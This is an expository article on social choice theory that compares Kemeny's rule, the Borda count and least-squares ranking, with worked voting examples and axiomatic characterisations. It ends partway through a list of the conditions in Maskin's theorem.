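# Kemeny's rule, the Borda count and least-squares ranking compared

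## Pairwise preferences and comparison graphs

Rank aggregation is the problem of turning many judgements into one ranking. The judgements may be ballots, star ratings, match results or a taster's verdicts on pairs of wines. The things being ranked, usually called alternatives, may be candidates, films, teams or policies. Social choice theorists, who study how groups reach decisions, have worked on the problem since the eighteenth century. Psychologists and statisticians took it up in the twentieth under the name of paired comparisons. Both fields convert the data, whatever its original format, into judgements that one alternative ranks above another, count those judgements for each pair, and build the ranking from the counts.

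Kemeny's rule picks the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgements. The Borda count adds up the votes each alternative receives across all its pairs and ranks by the total. Least squares gives each alternative a score, chosen so that the differences between scores are as close as possible to the observed margins. The three methods often agree, and when they differ, the difference can be traced to the pairwise counts.

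### From ballots, ratings and matches to margins

Take an election in which every voter ranks all the candidates. The full list of the voters' rankings is a profile. A voter who ranks A first, B second and C third (ABC for short) has made three pairwise judgements at once: A over B, A over C, and B over C. A ranking of n alternatives contains n(n−1)/2 of them. For each pair, count the voters who put i above j and those who put j above i, and turn the counts into shares. The margin is the difference:

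Y(i,j) = (share of comparisons preferring i to j) − (share preferring j to i)

Y(i,j) ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when i is ahead of j. Swapping i and j changes its sign, so Y(j,i) = −Y(i,j). A voter who ranks i and j equally counts towards the total but adds to neither share.

This section and later ones use an example profile of five voters, which is small enough to check by hand. Three voters rank A, B, C and the other two rank B, C, A.

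| Pair | Votes for the first | Votes for the second | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 2 | Y(A,B) = 0.2 |
| A against C | 3 | 2 | Y(A,C) = 0.2 |
| B against C | 5 | 0 | Y(B,C) = 1.0 |

All three methods need only these pairwise tallies, even though the tallies lose some information about the ballots. Two voters with exactly opposite rankings tie every pair 1:1, so the ballots ABC and CBA produce the same tallies as BAC and CAB.

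Ratings must first be converted into pairwise comparisons, and *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) lists four ways to do this. For two films, one can average the difference in stars over the viewers who rated both, or average the logarithm of the ratio. One can also record only which film each viewer rated higher, which gives the margin defined above, or take the logarithm of the odds that a viewer prefers one film to the other. The choice can change which film is ahead. Suppose three viewers give films i and j 5 and 4 stars, 4 and 3 stars, and 1 and 5 stars. Two of the three prefer i, so Y(i,j) = 1/3. But the average difference in stars is −2/3, which puts j ahead because the third viewer rated i so much lower than j.

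Match results can also be recorded with or without the size of the victory. *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data* (Singh, Iliopoulos and Davidov, 2024) treats a game in which team i scores a points and team j scores b points as a comparison with outcome a − b. Data that keep the size of a difference are called cardinal data. A league table based only on wins leaves out the size of each victory, and the margin is then wins minus losses, divided by games played.

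### The comparison graph

The comparison graph has a point for each alternative and an edge between any two that have been compared at least once. Each edge's weight is the number of comparisons between the two alternatives. Voting theorists also draw a graph whose edges carry the margins of victory instead, which *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* (2025) calls a margin graph. A single match and a thousand unanimous votes both produce a margin of 1.0, but their weights are 1 and 1,000.

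The five-voter profile gives a triangle with weight 5 on each side. In any election with full rankings, every pair has an edge and every edge has the same weight. Such data are complete and balanced. The results of a league in which each team plays every other team twice are also complete and balanced. A knockout cup is far from complete. Each match eliminates one team, so eight teams play seven matches, and 21 of the 28 pairs never meet.

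Large collections of ratings are usually incomplete and unbalanced. Jiang and colleagues give the example of the Netflix Prize data, a table of viewers against films with 99% of the entries missing. A few blockbusters had an enormous number of ratings and most films had a modest number, so the edges between blockbusters have far more weight than the rest. Classical voting theory was developed for complete and balanced data, and several of its neatest results require such data.

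### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

An alternative that beats every other in majority comparisons is a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who made such comparisons the basis of his theory of voting in 1785. In the five-voter profile A is the Condorcet winner, by 3:2 twice. (Some authors are more lenient: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* also admits an alternative that only ties with some of its rivals.)

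Condorcet gave two examples with 60 voters. In both, 23 voters rank A first, 19 rank B first and 18 rank C first, so A wins if only first places count. In the first example, as given on a history page of the Mathematical Association of America, C beats A by 37:23 and B by 41:19, so C is the Condorcet winner despite having the fewest first places. The second example changes only the rankings below first place. In Barnett's translation in *The French Connection*, A beats B by 33:27, B beats C by 42:18, and C beats A by 35:25. These majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner.

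A majority cycle occurs when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or form a longer loop of the same kind. The smallest profile of strict rankings that produces one has three voters, with ballots ABC, BCA and CAB. Each of the three majorities is 2:1, so each margin is one third. No single ranking agrees with all three majorities, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent.

If no two alternatives are tied, a profile with no Condorcet winner must contain a cycle. Every alternative then loses to some other, so a walk that moves from each alternative to one that beats it must eventually return to one it has already visited, since there are finitely many. A profile with a cycle can still have a Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner settles only the top of the ranking. Saari (2022), in *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, Voting Theory, and the Traveling Salesperson Problem*, describes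 five alternatives of which one beats all the others, one loses to all the others, and the remaining three form a cycle.

Condorcet also counted the possible patterns of majorities. Three alternatives make three pairs, and each pair can go either way, which gives eight patterns. Six of them are orders and two are cycles. With four alternatives there are 64 patterns and only 24 orders; with five, there are 1,024 patterns and 120 orders. These counts don't measure how often real electorates produce a cycle. According to Barnett, Condorcet still favored pairwise voting despite the paradox. He took a cycle as a sign that the voters' opinions were uncertain and proposed a way to repair it.

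In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote down conditions that a voting method ought to meet and proved that no method meets them all when there are more than two alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions. The method must accept every possible profile. It must always return an ordering, which may contain ties but not cycles. If every voter strictly prefers x to y, the result must rank x above y. There must be no dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preferences always prevail whatever the others want. Finally, the result for x and y must depend only on how the voters rank x against y, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

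Pairwise majority voting can produce cycles, so it does not return an order for every profile. The Borda count never produces a cycle, but it violates independence because, on some profiles, the order of x and y depends on voters' opinions of a third alternative. By Arrow's theorem, the same is true of any other method that returns an order for every profile, respects unanimity and has no dictator. The theorem does not establish how often this happens, and it covers only methods based on rankings, not those that use star ratings or point differences.

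### Orders, scores and two kinds of consistency

An order shows which alternatives rank above which, and scores also show by how much. For example, the scores 10, 9 and 1 give the same order as 10, 2 and 1, but the middle alternative is close to the top one in the first set and close to the bottom one in the second. Any set of scores yields an order, with a tie where two scores are equal, but infinitely many sets of scores fit a given order. Kemeny's rule returns an order, while the Borda count and least squares return scores, which are then sorted to produce the ranking.

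Pairwise preferences can be ordinally consistent or, more strictly, cardinally consistent. Greco, Siraj and Lundy (2021), in *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees*, explain the difference with someone choosing a car. If price matters more to the buyer than speed, and speed more than looks, ordinal consistency requires only that price matter more than looks. Cardinal consistency also requires the amounts to agree. If price matters twice as much as speed, and speed three times as much as looks, then price should matter six times as much as looks. A buyer who says price matters three times as much as looks is ordinally but not cardinally consistent.

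Ratios multiply along a chain, whereas margins add. A set of margins is ordinally consistent when it contains no majority cycle. It is cardinally consistent when every three alternatives satisfy

Y(i,j) + Y(j,k) = Y(i,k)

which is the condition that Saari calls strong transitivity. On complete data it holds exactly when there are scores s with Y(i,j) = s(i) − s(j) for every pair. One direction is immediate, since s(j) cancels when the two differences are added. For the other, give one alternative the score 0 and every other alternative its margin over that one; the equation then supplies all the remaining margins. So n − 1 numbers determine the whole table. With ten alternatives, 9 margins would have to fix all 45, and real data will rarely be so obliging.

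The literature uses two sign conventions. If Y(i,j) is positive when i is ahead, the matching difference is s(i) − s(j), which is the form Singh and colleagues use. Jiang and colleagues begin with s(j) − s(i), so that a positive entry for (i,j) means j is ahead, and then switch to s(i) − s(j) when they restate the problem in matrices. Formulas from the opening part of their paper need a change of sign to match the definitions above.

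In the five-voter profile, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, which gives the order ABC with no cycle. But no three scores can have differences that match all three margins. If they did, Y(A,C) would equal Y(A,B) + Y(B,C), which is 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2, but Y(A,C) is only 0.2.

There are grades between the two kinds of consistency. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) defines three standard levels of stochastic transitivity. Suppose i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time. Weak transitivity requires that i beat k at least half the time. Moderate transitivity requires that i beat k at a rate no lower than the smaller of the first two rates, and strong transitivity requires a rate no lower than the larger. With voters' shares in place of probabilities, the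 five-voter profile has 0.6 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C, so it satisfies weak and moderate transitivity but not strong.

Cardinal consistency, the stricter kind, matters when data sets are merged. Saari gives an example in which one data set has A ahead of B by 2, B ahead of C by 2 and A ahead of C by 1, while another has B ahead of A by 1, C ahead of B by 1 and C ahead of A by 2. The first gives the order ABC and the second gives CBA. Adding them produces a cycle in which A leads B, B leads C and C leads A, each by 1. This cannot happen if both data sets are cardinally consistent, because adding differences of scores gives differences of the summed scores.

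Whether the numbers add up also depends on the scale. Suppose A beats B three times as often as it loses, B beats C three times as often as it loses, and A beats C nine times as often as it loses. The odds multiply (3 × 3 = 9), so their logarithms add up and are cardinally consistent. The Bradley–Terry model, which is a standard way to derive winning odds from the alternatives' strengths, would fit these odds exactly. The margins for the same results are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which do not add up because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

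Statistical work has mostly assumed that pairwise preferences add up. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, call this assumption nearly universal and seldom checked. Using their own tests, they found persistent cyclical structure in National Basketball Association results. Checking every triple is enough when the data are complete, but not when the comparison graph has gaps. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which every triangle is consistent but the preferences run in a circle through six alternatives.

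Jiang and colleagues measure the inconsistency of a triple by its curl, the sum Y(i,j) + Y(j,k) + Y(k,i), which is zero exactly when Y(i,j) + Y(j,k) = Y(i,k). The curl is never zero for a single judge who always prefers one of the two alternatives. Its size is 3 if the judge's preferences are cyclic and 1 if they form an ordinary ranking. Even a unanimous electorate is therefore cardinally inconsistent. If everyone votes ABC, the margins of A over B, B over C and A over C are all 1.0, and the curl is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The curl is also 1 for the five-voter profile (0.2 + 1.0 − 0.2) and for the perfect cycle of ABC, BCA and CAB, where the three margins are one third each. Each of these three ballots has a curl of 1, so any mix of them does too. The curl alone therefore does not distinguish complete agreement from complete deadlock, and it means little unless compared with the overall size of the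 margins.

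## The case for Kemeny's rule

If the margin of A over C isn't the sum of the margins of A over B and B over C, no set of scores can match all three margins exactly. There can still be a good order, because an order only has to put one alternative of each pair above the other.

### Counting disagreements

John Kemeny proposed his rule in 1959. According to Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, he wanted to find a consensus among experts who had ranked the same alternatives, and he began by asking how far apart two rankings are. A few geometric conditions, including the triangle inequality, left only one possible measure. For strict rankings it amounts to the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. The distance between ABC and BCA is 2 because they disagree about A and B and about A and C,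 but agree about B and C. A ranking and its exact reverse disagree on every pair.

Write d(r, r_v) for the distance between a ranking r and the ranking of voter v. Kemeny's rule selects the r that minimises

total disagreements = sum of d(r, r_v) over all voters v

Any ranking that reaches the minimum is a Kemeny order. Three alternatives have only six orders, so trying them all is easy for the five-voter profile (three ballots ABC, two BCA).

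| Order | Distance from each ABC ballot | Distance from each BCA ballot | Total disagreements | Majorities overturned, with margins in votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 2 | 4 | none |
| BAC | 1 | 1 | 5 | A over B (1) |
| BCA | 2 | 0 | 6 | A over B (1), A over C (1) |
| ACB | 1 | 3 | 9 | B over C (5) |
| CAB | 2 | 2 | 10 | A over C (1), B over C (5) |
| CBA | 3 | 1 | 11 | all three (7) |

The Kemeny order is ABC, which contradicts 4 of the 15 judgements on the ballots. BAC contradicts only one more.

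### Overturning majorities

The last column of the table leads to the same ranking of the six orders. Suppose the voters split 3:2 on a pair. An order that follows the majority contradicts two voters, and an order that goes against it contradicts three, which is the same two plus the margin of one. So every order contradicts at least the minority on every pair, and it contradicts more only where it overturns a majority. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, writes the total as

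total disagreements = (minority votes, summed over all pairs) + (margins of the overturned majorities)

The first term is the same for every order. In the five-voter profile it is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, and adding the margins in the last column gives the totals in the table. Minimising disagreements is therefore the same as minimising the total margin of the majorities overturned.

Graph theorists call this problem minimum feedback arc set. An arrow runs from the winner to the loser of each pair, weighted by the margin in votes, and the problem is to find the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose reversal leaves no cycle. It is NP-hard, even with three voters. If the majorities contain no cycle, the rule reverses nothing and returns an order that agrees with all of them, so the sizes of the margins matter only when there is a cycle. In Condorcet's cyclic example with 60 voters, A beats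 B by 6 votes, B beats C by 24, and C beats A by 10. The rule reverses the weakest majority, A over B, and returns BCA.

A Condorcet winner always comes first in a Kemeny order. If it were any lower, it would be directly below an alternative that it beats, and swapping the two would reduce the total. By the same argument, if all the alternatives can be divided into a sequence of groups so that every member of an earlier group beats every member of a later one, every Kemeny order keeps the groups in that sequence. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (Phung and Hamel, 2025) calls this the extended Condorcet criterion. With Saari's five alternatives, the one that beats all the others comes first, the one that loses to all the others comes last, and only the order of the three in the cycle remains to be settled.

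### The argument from axioms

Kemeny's axioms concerned the distance between rankings, but Young and Levenglick thought the important properties were those of the decision rule itself. They considered rules that assign to every profile a set of one or more orders, with several if there is a tie, and imposed three conditions.

- Neutrality: the rule treats all alternatives alike, so renaming them in the ballots renames them in the result and changes nothing else.
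- Reinforcement, which they call consistency: if two separate electorates have at least one order in common among their results, the result for the merged electorate is exactly the orders they have in common.
- The Condorcet property: if a majority prefers i to j, no order in the result has j immediately above i. If i and j tie, an order with the two next to each other is in the result exactly when the same order with the two swapped is in it.

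The Condorcet property applies only to neighbours in the ranking because no order can agree with every majority when the majorities form a cycle. In Condorcet's example, the order BCA places B above A although a majority prefers A to B. This doesn't violate the property because C is between them.

Kemeny's rule meets all three conditions. Neutrality is clear from the definition. The Condorcet property holds because swapping two neighbours in an order changes the count for that pair only. Reinforcement holds because the total for a merged electorate is the sum of the two separate totals. If some order minimises both totals, the orders that minimise the sum are exactly those that minimise both.

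Young and Levenglick proved that no other rule meets all three. Their proof first shows that such a rule can depend only on the margins. If two electorates have the same margins, a third can be chosen whose margins cancel them. Merging the third with either of the others produces a tie on every pair, so by the Condorcet property every order is in the result. If all three are merged, reinforcement requires the outcome to equal the first electorate's result and, by the same reasoning, the second's, so those two results are the same. In the rest of the proof, each possible table of margins is a point in space. Reinforcement makes the region where a given order wins convex, so flat boundaries separate the regions, and the other conditions force those boundaries to lie exactly where two orders have the same total.

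Their full theorem uses a weaker premise than the Condorcet property: an alternative that ties with every other may be placed anywhere in the order. Only three neutral rules satisfy both this premise and reinforcement: Kemeny's rule, its reverse, and the rule that always declares all orders tied. Also requiring the result to match the voter's ranking when there is only one voter leaves only Kemeny's rule.

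That premise is probably the best place to start for anyone who wants to dispute the theorem. Suppose one voter ranks A, B, C and another ranks B, C, A. A ties with B and with C, and both voters prefer B to C. Under Kemeny's rule, A can come first, second or last. It seems at least as natural to put A between B and C, as a method that adds up points would.

### Reinforcement for rankings and for winners

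Reinforcement is better known as a condition on winners. If two electorates both choose A, the merged electorate should also choose A. No rule that always picks the Condorcet winner can meet this version on all profiles. Young and Levenglick credit Bengt Hansson with the short proof they give, which uses small numbers.

In the three-ballot cycle of ABC, BCA and CAB, the rule must choose someone, and by symmetry we can assume it chooses A, alone or in a tie. In a second electorate of seven, four voters rank A, C, B and three rank C, A, B. A is the Condorcet winner here, beating C by 4:3 and B by 7:0, so a rule that respects majorities chooses only A. Since A is the only candidate chosen in both electorates, reinforcement requires the rule to choose only A when they are merged. But among the ten voters together, A and C tie 5:5 and both beat B, so a rule that respects majorities must choose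 both A and C.

With two copies of the cycle instead of one, C beats A by 7:6 and B by 9:4, so C becomes the Condorcet winner.

Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement in the same example when the condition is applied to whole rankings. The cycle has three Kemeny orders, ABC, BCA and CAB, while the electorate of seven has only ACB. A can come first in both electorates, but they share no complete order, so reinforcement does not restrict the merged result, which is a tie between ACB and CAB.

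So the reinforcement in the theorem does not extend to single winners. Two districts can each elect the same person under Kemeny's rule, and that person can still lose when their ballots are counted together. The argument for the rule is much stronger when the goal is a ranking.

### Local independence

Kemeny's rule, like the Borda count, violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. In Condorcet's cyclic example, the Kemeny order BCA ranks B above A, but if C withdraws, A beats B by 33 to 27. Young, in *Optimal Group Decisions*, showed that the rule is characterised by a slightly weaker condition called local independence, which requires that any set of consecutive alternatives in a Kemeny order keep the same order when ranked alone.

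This property holds because rearranging the alternatives within a block affects only the pairs with both members inside it. A better arrangement of the block by itself would therefore improve the whole order, which is already the best available. In BCA, the neighbours B and C keep their order when ranked alone (42:18), and so do C and A (35:25), but B and A, which are not neighbours, do not.

For a list of job applicants, this means that those who finish below the top five don't affect the order within the top five. If the first choice turns down the offer, the committee can go down the rest of the list without a recount. But a recount may change the order of the remaining applicants if someone in the middle withdraws.

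### Ties and the size of preferences

Kemeny's rule may return several orders. Phung and Hamel give an example with four voters and eight candidates in which eight orders tie at 35 disagreements each. Candidate 3 can stand anywhere from first to fourth, and candidates 1 and 7 can change places. Either candidate 2 or candidate 3 can come first. These ties come from pairs on which the voters split evenly, but cycles can also cause ties. Muravyov (2013), who applies the rule to measurement problems, warns that there can be considerably more than one optimal order.

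A defender can reply that the ties reflect the ballots. All eight orders in the example agree on 24 of the 28 pairs, and all of them put candidate 6 last. Phung and Hamel's method finds those 24 pairs without listing the tied orders, so a user can report them and leave the other four open. That is reasonable for a survey or a scientific comparison, but it is less helpful to a committee that must choose one candidate, because a tie-break based on the candidates' names or numbers would violate neutrality.

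The rule also ignores how strongly anyone prefers one alternative to another. A voter who ranks A first contributes one judgement for A over B, whether B is second or hundredth. Even the size of a majority often makes no difference. In the five-voter profile, B's lead over C could shrink from 5:0 to 3:2 and the result would still be ABC.

When the original data are numbers, such as hotel prices or guest ratings, any method based on rankings discards information that a weighted average would keep. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024) raise this objection in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* and answer that averaging requires a common scale. Prices run into the hundreds and lower is better, while ratings run from 0 to 10 and higher is better, and there may be no principled way to convert one into the other. Rankings avoid the conversion and are also less sensitive to extreme values.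 Their answer is convincing for hotels but much less so for football scores, which already share a unit.

### A bare majority and Squared Kemeny

If more than half of the ballots are identical, the Kemeny order is the ranking on those ballots. A majority agrees with each of its pairwise judgements, so it overrules no majority. In the five-voter profile, the three ABC voters make the Kemeny order ABC, however the other two vote.

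Lederer and colleagues accept this behaviour in elections and in the search for a correct ranking, where the Kemeny order is the most likely true one under a standard model of random error. They object to it when the rankings represent criteria to be blended. If a traveller wants hotels sorted 60% by price, 30% by reviews and 10% by location, Kemeny's rule sorts them by price alone. A criterion with less than half the weight can also determine much of the order. When Lederer and colleagues ranked cities by income per head (40%), air quality (30%) and sunshine (30%), the first seven places in the Kemeny order were the same as in the income ranking.

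Their remedy also comes from Kemeny, who had proposed two ways of finding a consensus and left the choice open. One, which he called the median, is the rule now named after him. The other, the mean, squares each voter's distance before adding:

Squared Kemeny: minimise the sum of d(r, r_v)² over all voters v

Squaring penalizes one large disagreement more than several small ones. For the five-voter profile, the total is 3×0² + 2×2² = 8 for ABC, 3×2² + 2×0² = 12 for BCA, and 3×1² + 2×1² = 5 for BAC. The remaining orders have totals of 20 or more. Squared Kemeny therefore returns BAC, a compromise no voter submitted.

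Kemeny's rule behaves like a median and Squared Kemeny like a mean, as an example from Lederer and colleagues shows. They describe a sequence of eleven rankings of five alternatives, from *abcde* at position 0 to its reverse at position 10, with each step swapping one pair. If 30% of the weight is at position 0, 30% at position 2, 10% at position 4 and 30% at position 10, Kemeny's rule selects position 2, the median, and Squared Kemeny selects position 4, the mean.

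When a profile contains only two different rankings, Squared Kemeny divides the disputed pairs between them in proportion to their weights, rounded to whole pairs. The ballots ABC and BCA disagree on two pairs. If one ballot has 60% of the weight, its share is 1.2 pairs, which rounds to one, so the result agrees with each ballot on one pair. Lederer and colleagues tried the rule on six hotels in New Haven, whose rankings by price and by guest score disagreed on ten pairs. With 70% of the weight on price, the result followed the price ranking on seven of those pairs and the score ranking on the other three.

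Squared Kemeny is provably the only rule that satisfies this proportionality condition together with neutrality, reinforcement and continuity (a large enough group of voters can always overrule a smaller one). Kemeny's rule also satisfies the last three, so they give no reason to prefer either rule. The choice depends on whether a 60% majority should decide everything in dispute or only about 60% of it.

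Squared Kemeny's proportionality has drawbacks. In the five-voter profile, its result BAC puts B above A, although A is the Condorcet winner. Young and Levenglick dismissed the mean for this kind of result. The proportionality guarantee also weakens when there are more than two different rankings. With six alternatives, Squared Kemeny can return the exact reverse of a ranking that holds about 17% of the weight. It is also open to a form of manipulation that Kemeny's rule prevents, in which a voter misreports a ranking to move the result to an order between the honest result and the voter's true ranking. These seem good reasons to keep Kemeny's rule for elections, but they matter very little for sorting hotels, where a list that ignores 40% of the user's instructions is plainly the worse product.

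### Squared distances and squared margins

Squared Kemeny is easily confused with least squares because both minimise a sum of squares. In squared Kemeny, each term is the square of one voter's total number of disagreements with an order, whereas in least squares it is the square of the gap between one pair's margin and the difference between that pair's scores.

The pairwise margins determine the result of least squares, but not that of Squared Kemeny. If two voters submit the ballots ABC and CBA, every pair of alternatives is tied, and the same is true of BAC and CAB. In both cases, least squares gives all three alternatives equal scores, and all six orders tie under Kemeny's rule. Squared Kemeny selects only four orders in each case. In the first it excludes ABC and CBA, because each is at distance 3 from one of the voters, and in the second it excludes BAC and CAB.

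Ordinary Kemeny, which has no square in its definition, is actually the closer relative of least squares. Zwicker (2004), in *Note on an Extension of a Theorem of Saari and Merlin*, represents each ranking as a list of numbers, one for each pair: +1 if the ranking puts the first alternative of the pair above the second, and −1 if it does not. Averaging these lists over the voters gives the margins. The Kemeny order is then the order whose list is nearest to the margins in ordinary Euclidean distance. To see why, let Z be the order's number for a pair and Y the margin. The squared gap is

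(Z − Y)² = 1 − 2ZY + Y²

because Z² is always 1. Only the middle term depends on the order, and the sum of the products ZY is larger the fewer judgements the order contradicts. For the five-voter profile, with margins 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0, the squared distance is 1.28 for ABC, 2.08 for BAC and 2.88 for BCA. Each additional disagreement adds 0.8.

Jiang and colleagues treat ranking as a search through a class of global rankings for the one with the smallest pairwise loss. On complete and balanced data, Kemeny's rule and least squares can use the same squared loss and differ only in the class they search, which is orders for Kemeny's rule and sets of scores for least squares. If A's margin over B is 0.2, an order can assign the pair only +1 or −1, while a set of scores can assign any difference, provided that the differences for A over B and B over C sum to the difference for A over C.

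## The case for the Borda count

The Borda count uses the size of every majority, which Kemeny's rule often ignores. Jean-Charles de Borda devised the method in 1770, although Nicholas of Cusa had proposed it in 1435.

### Two definitions of the score

On a ballot that ranks n alternatives, first place earns n − 1 points, second place n − 2, and so on down to 0 for last place. An alternative's Borda score is its total over all the ballots. The score can also be defined as the number of votes the alternative receives in all its pairwise comparisons. The proof that these are equal takes two lines:

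1. An alternative in place k earns n − k points, and exactly n − k alternatives stand below it on that ballot.
2. Each alternative below it is one pairwise vote in its favour, so points and votes agree on every ballot and therefore in total.

For the five-voter profile (three ballots ABC, two BCA), the scores are:

| Alternative | Points from the ABC ballots | Points from the BCA ballots | Pairwise votes | Borda score |
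|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 3 against B, 3 against C | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 2 against A, 5 against C | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 against A, 0 against B | 2 |

The Borda order is BAC, the same compromise that Squared Kemeny returns. B comes first even though A beats both B and C head to head, because A wins each contest by only one vote, while B beats C by five.

### Condorcet winners and losers

The Borda count can therefore pass over a Condorcet winner, but it always gives one an above-average score. With v voters, the two alternatives in a comparison share v votes, an average of v/2 each. Every alternative takes part in n − 1 comparisons, so the average Borda score is (n − 1)v/2. A Condorcet winner gets more than v/2 votes in every comparison, so its total is above average. A Condorcet loser, which loses to every other alternative, gets fewer than v/2 each time, so its total is below average.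 The Borda count thus never ranks a Condorcet winner last or a Condorcet loser first, and it always ranks the winner above the loser.

Saari writes the Borda score as the average score plus half the sum of the alternative's pairwise margins, counted in votes. In the five-voter profile, the average score is 5. A's margins of 1 and 1 add one point, and B's margins of −1 and 5 add two.

Counting only first places offers no such protection. In Condorcet's first example with 60 voters, the Condorcet winner C has the fewest first places. But C's Borda score is 37 + 41 = 78, against an average of 60. A can reach at most 64, even if every voter who ranks C first prefers A to B, so C wins the Borda count easily.

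Positional rules award a fixed number of points for each place and rank the alternatives by their totals. Saari showed that the Borda count is the only positional rule whose outcome depends on the pairwise tallies alone. To check this with three alternatives, let first place earn 1 point, second place t and last place 0. The ballots ABC and CBA give the same pairwise tallies as BAC and CAB. From the first two ballots, A and C score 1 each and B scores 2t. From the other two, B and C score 1 each and A scores 2t. A rule that uses only the tallies must give the same result both times, which requires 2t = 1. Second place is then worth half as much as first, as in the Borda count.

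Fitting the pairwise margins is a reason to prefer equal steps in points between places, because the Borda scores are the orthogonal projection of the margins onto the cardinally consistent tables. This matters only to someone who already thinks the pairwise tallies are the right thing to summarise. *Scoring Rules as Least-Squares Estimators* (Fujishige and Nakada, 2026) shows that under any positional rule, the average points per ballot are the scores closest, in squared distance, to the points on the individual ballots, so fitting the ballots well is no reason to prefer equal steps.

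### Young's axioms

In 1974, in *An Axiomatization of Borda's Rule*, Young considered rules that choose one or more winners for an electorate of any size. He proved that only the Borda count meets four conditions. Two of them are neutrality and the version of reinforcement that applies to winners. The other two are new:

- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, that voter's first choice wins.
- Cancellation: if every pair is tied, every alternative wins.

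The Borda count meets all four. Scores from two electorates add up, so an alternative with the highest total in both also has the highest total when the electorates merge. If every pair is tied, every alternative has the same score.

The other direction follows from results already mentioned. A rule that satisfies reinforcement and cancellation depends only on the margins, by the same argument that Young and Levenglick later used for Kemeny's rule. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, cites another theorem of Young's, that any rule that satisfies reinforcement and treats voters alike and alternatives alike must be positional. A positional rule that depends only on the margins must have equal steps in points between successive places. Faithfulness then excludes the reversed Borda count and the rule that always declares a tie.

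No rule can both satisfy reinforcement for winners and always pick the Condorcet winner. In the example that showed this, the Borda count satisfies reinforcement but does not always pick the Condorcet winner. The three-ballot cycle gives A, B and C 3 points each. The electorate of seven, with four ballots ACB and three CAB, gives A 11 points, C 10 and B 0. When the two are merged, A wins with 14 points to C's 13 and B's 3, as reinforcement requires. Adding a second copy of the cycle makes C the Condorcet winner, but A still leads by 17 points to 16. Whether that is a virtue depends on whether ballots that treat the three candidates symmetrically should be able to change the winner.

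### When the last-placed alternative withdraws

The Borda count ranks B ahead of A in the five-voter election. If C withdraws, three ballots rank A above B and two rank B above A, so A wins, even though no voter has changed their mind about A and B. C was never a serious contender, since all five voters prefer B to C.

Each of the three ABC voters gives A one point more than B, a total lead of three. Each of the two BCA voters gives B two points more than A, a total lead of four, so B finishes one point ahead. The BCA voters give B the second point only because they rank C between B and A. Condorcet objected to the Borda count for this reason, saying that it relied on irrelevant factors and was bound to lead to error.

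By Arrow's theorem, every reasonable rule has this fault on some profiles. Kemeny's rule has it only when there is a majority cycle or a tie, but the Borda count has it in this example, where there is neither. The Borda count also violates local independence, since B and A are adjacent in the order BAC but change places when ranked alone. If a committee ranks job applicants by Borda score, its first choice may therefore change when the applicant in last place withdraws.

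### Counting the alternatives in between

Maskin accepts that a voting rule should prevent spoilers, but argues that Arrow's independence condition forbids much more than spoilers. His example of a spoiler uses three candidates from the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 25% rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump, and 35% rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio. Trump has the most first places, although 60% prefer Kasich to Trump. If the 25% who rank Rubio first moved him to last, Kasich would have 60% of the first places. Rubio is a spoiler because he takes first places that Kasich would otherwise have had.

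In the five-voter profile, C takes no first-place votes from A or B. Maskin treats an absent candidate as one whom every voter ranks last, so C's withdrawal amounts to the two BCA voters changing their ballots to BAC. He argues that this change removes information, because a voter who puts C between B and A probably prefers B to A more strongly than one who ranks B directly above A.

The argument needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that an observer who knows nothing about the alternatives regards every assignment of a voter's utilities to them as equally likely. Suppose a voter's utilities for A, B and C are 10, 6 and 0, in some order. If C is in the middle, the utilities of A and B differ by 10. If C is at the top they differ by 6, and if C is at the bottom they differ by 4. The same pattern holds for any three different utilities, so the expected gap between two alternatives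 is larger when the third lies between them.

Maskin therefore weakens Arrow's condition. Under his modified independence of irrelevant alternatives, or MIIA, two profiles must give the same result for x and y if every voter ranks x and y in the same order, with the same number of alternatives between them, in both profiles. The Borda count satisfies MIIA because the difference in points between x and y on a ballot is one more than the number of alternatives between them. Counting first places violates MIIA. In the primary example, moving Rubio from first to last changes the result between Kasich and Trump without putting anyone between them.

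Kemeny's rule violates it too. Suppose two of seven voters submit the ballot ABC, three submit BCA and two submit CAB. The majorities form a cycle, with A over B by 4:3, B over C by 5:2 and C over A by 5:2, so Kemeny's rule overturns the weakest majority and returns BCA. If the two CAB voters then move C to last place, A is still directly above B on their ballots, but the Kemeny order becomes ABC, with A now above B. Under the Borda count, B is two points ahead of A both before and after the change.

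### Maskin's theorem and its successors

Maskin's theorem concerns rules that rank the alternatives for every profile of strict rankings, possibly with ties. Besides MIIA and neutrality it has four conditions, all of them mild:

- Anonymity: all voters count alike.

- Positive responsiveness: if x rises relative to y on some ballots, x cannot fall relative to y in the result, and if voters switch from y to x when the two are tied, x moves ahead.
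- Ranking consistency: if separate groups of voters all produce the same ranking without ties, its top alternative also comes first when the groups merge.
- Continuity: the result for two alternatives cannot jump from one strict order to the other without passing through a tie.

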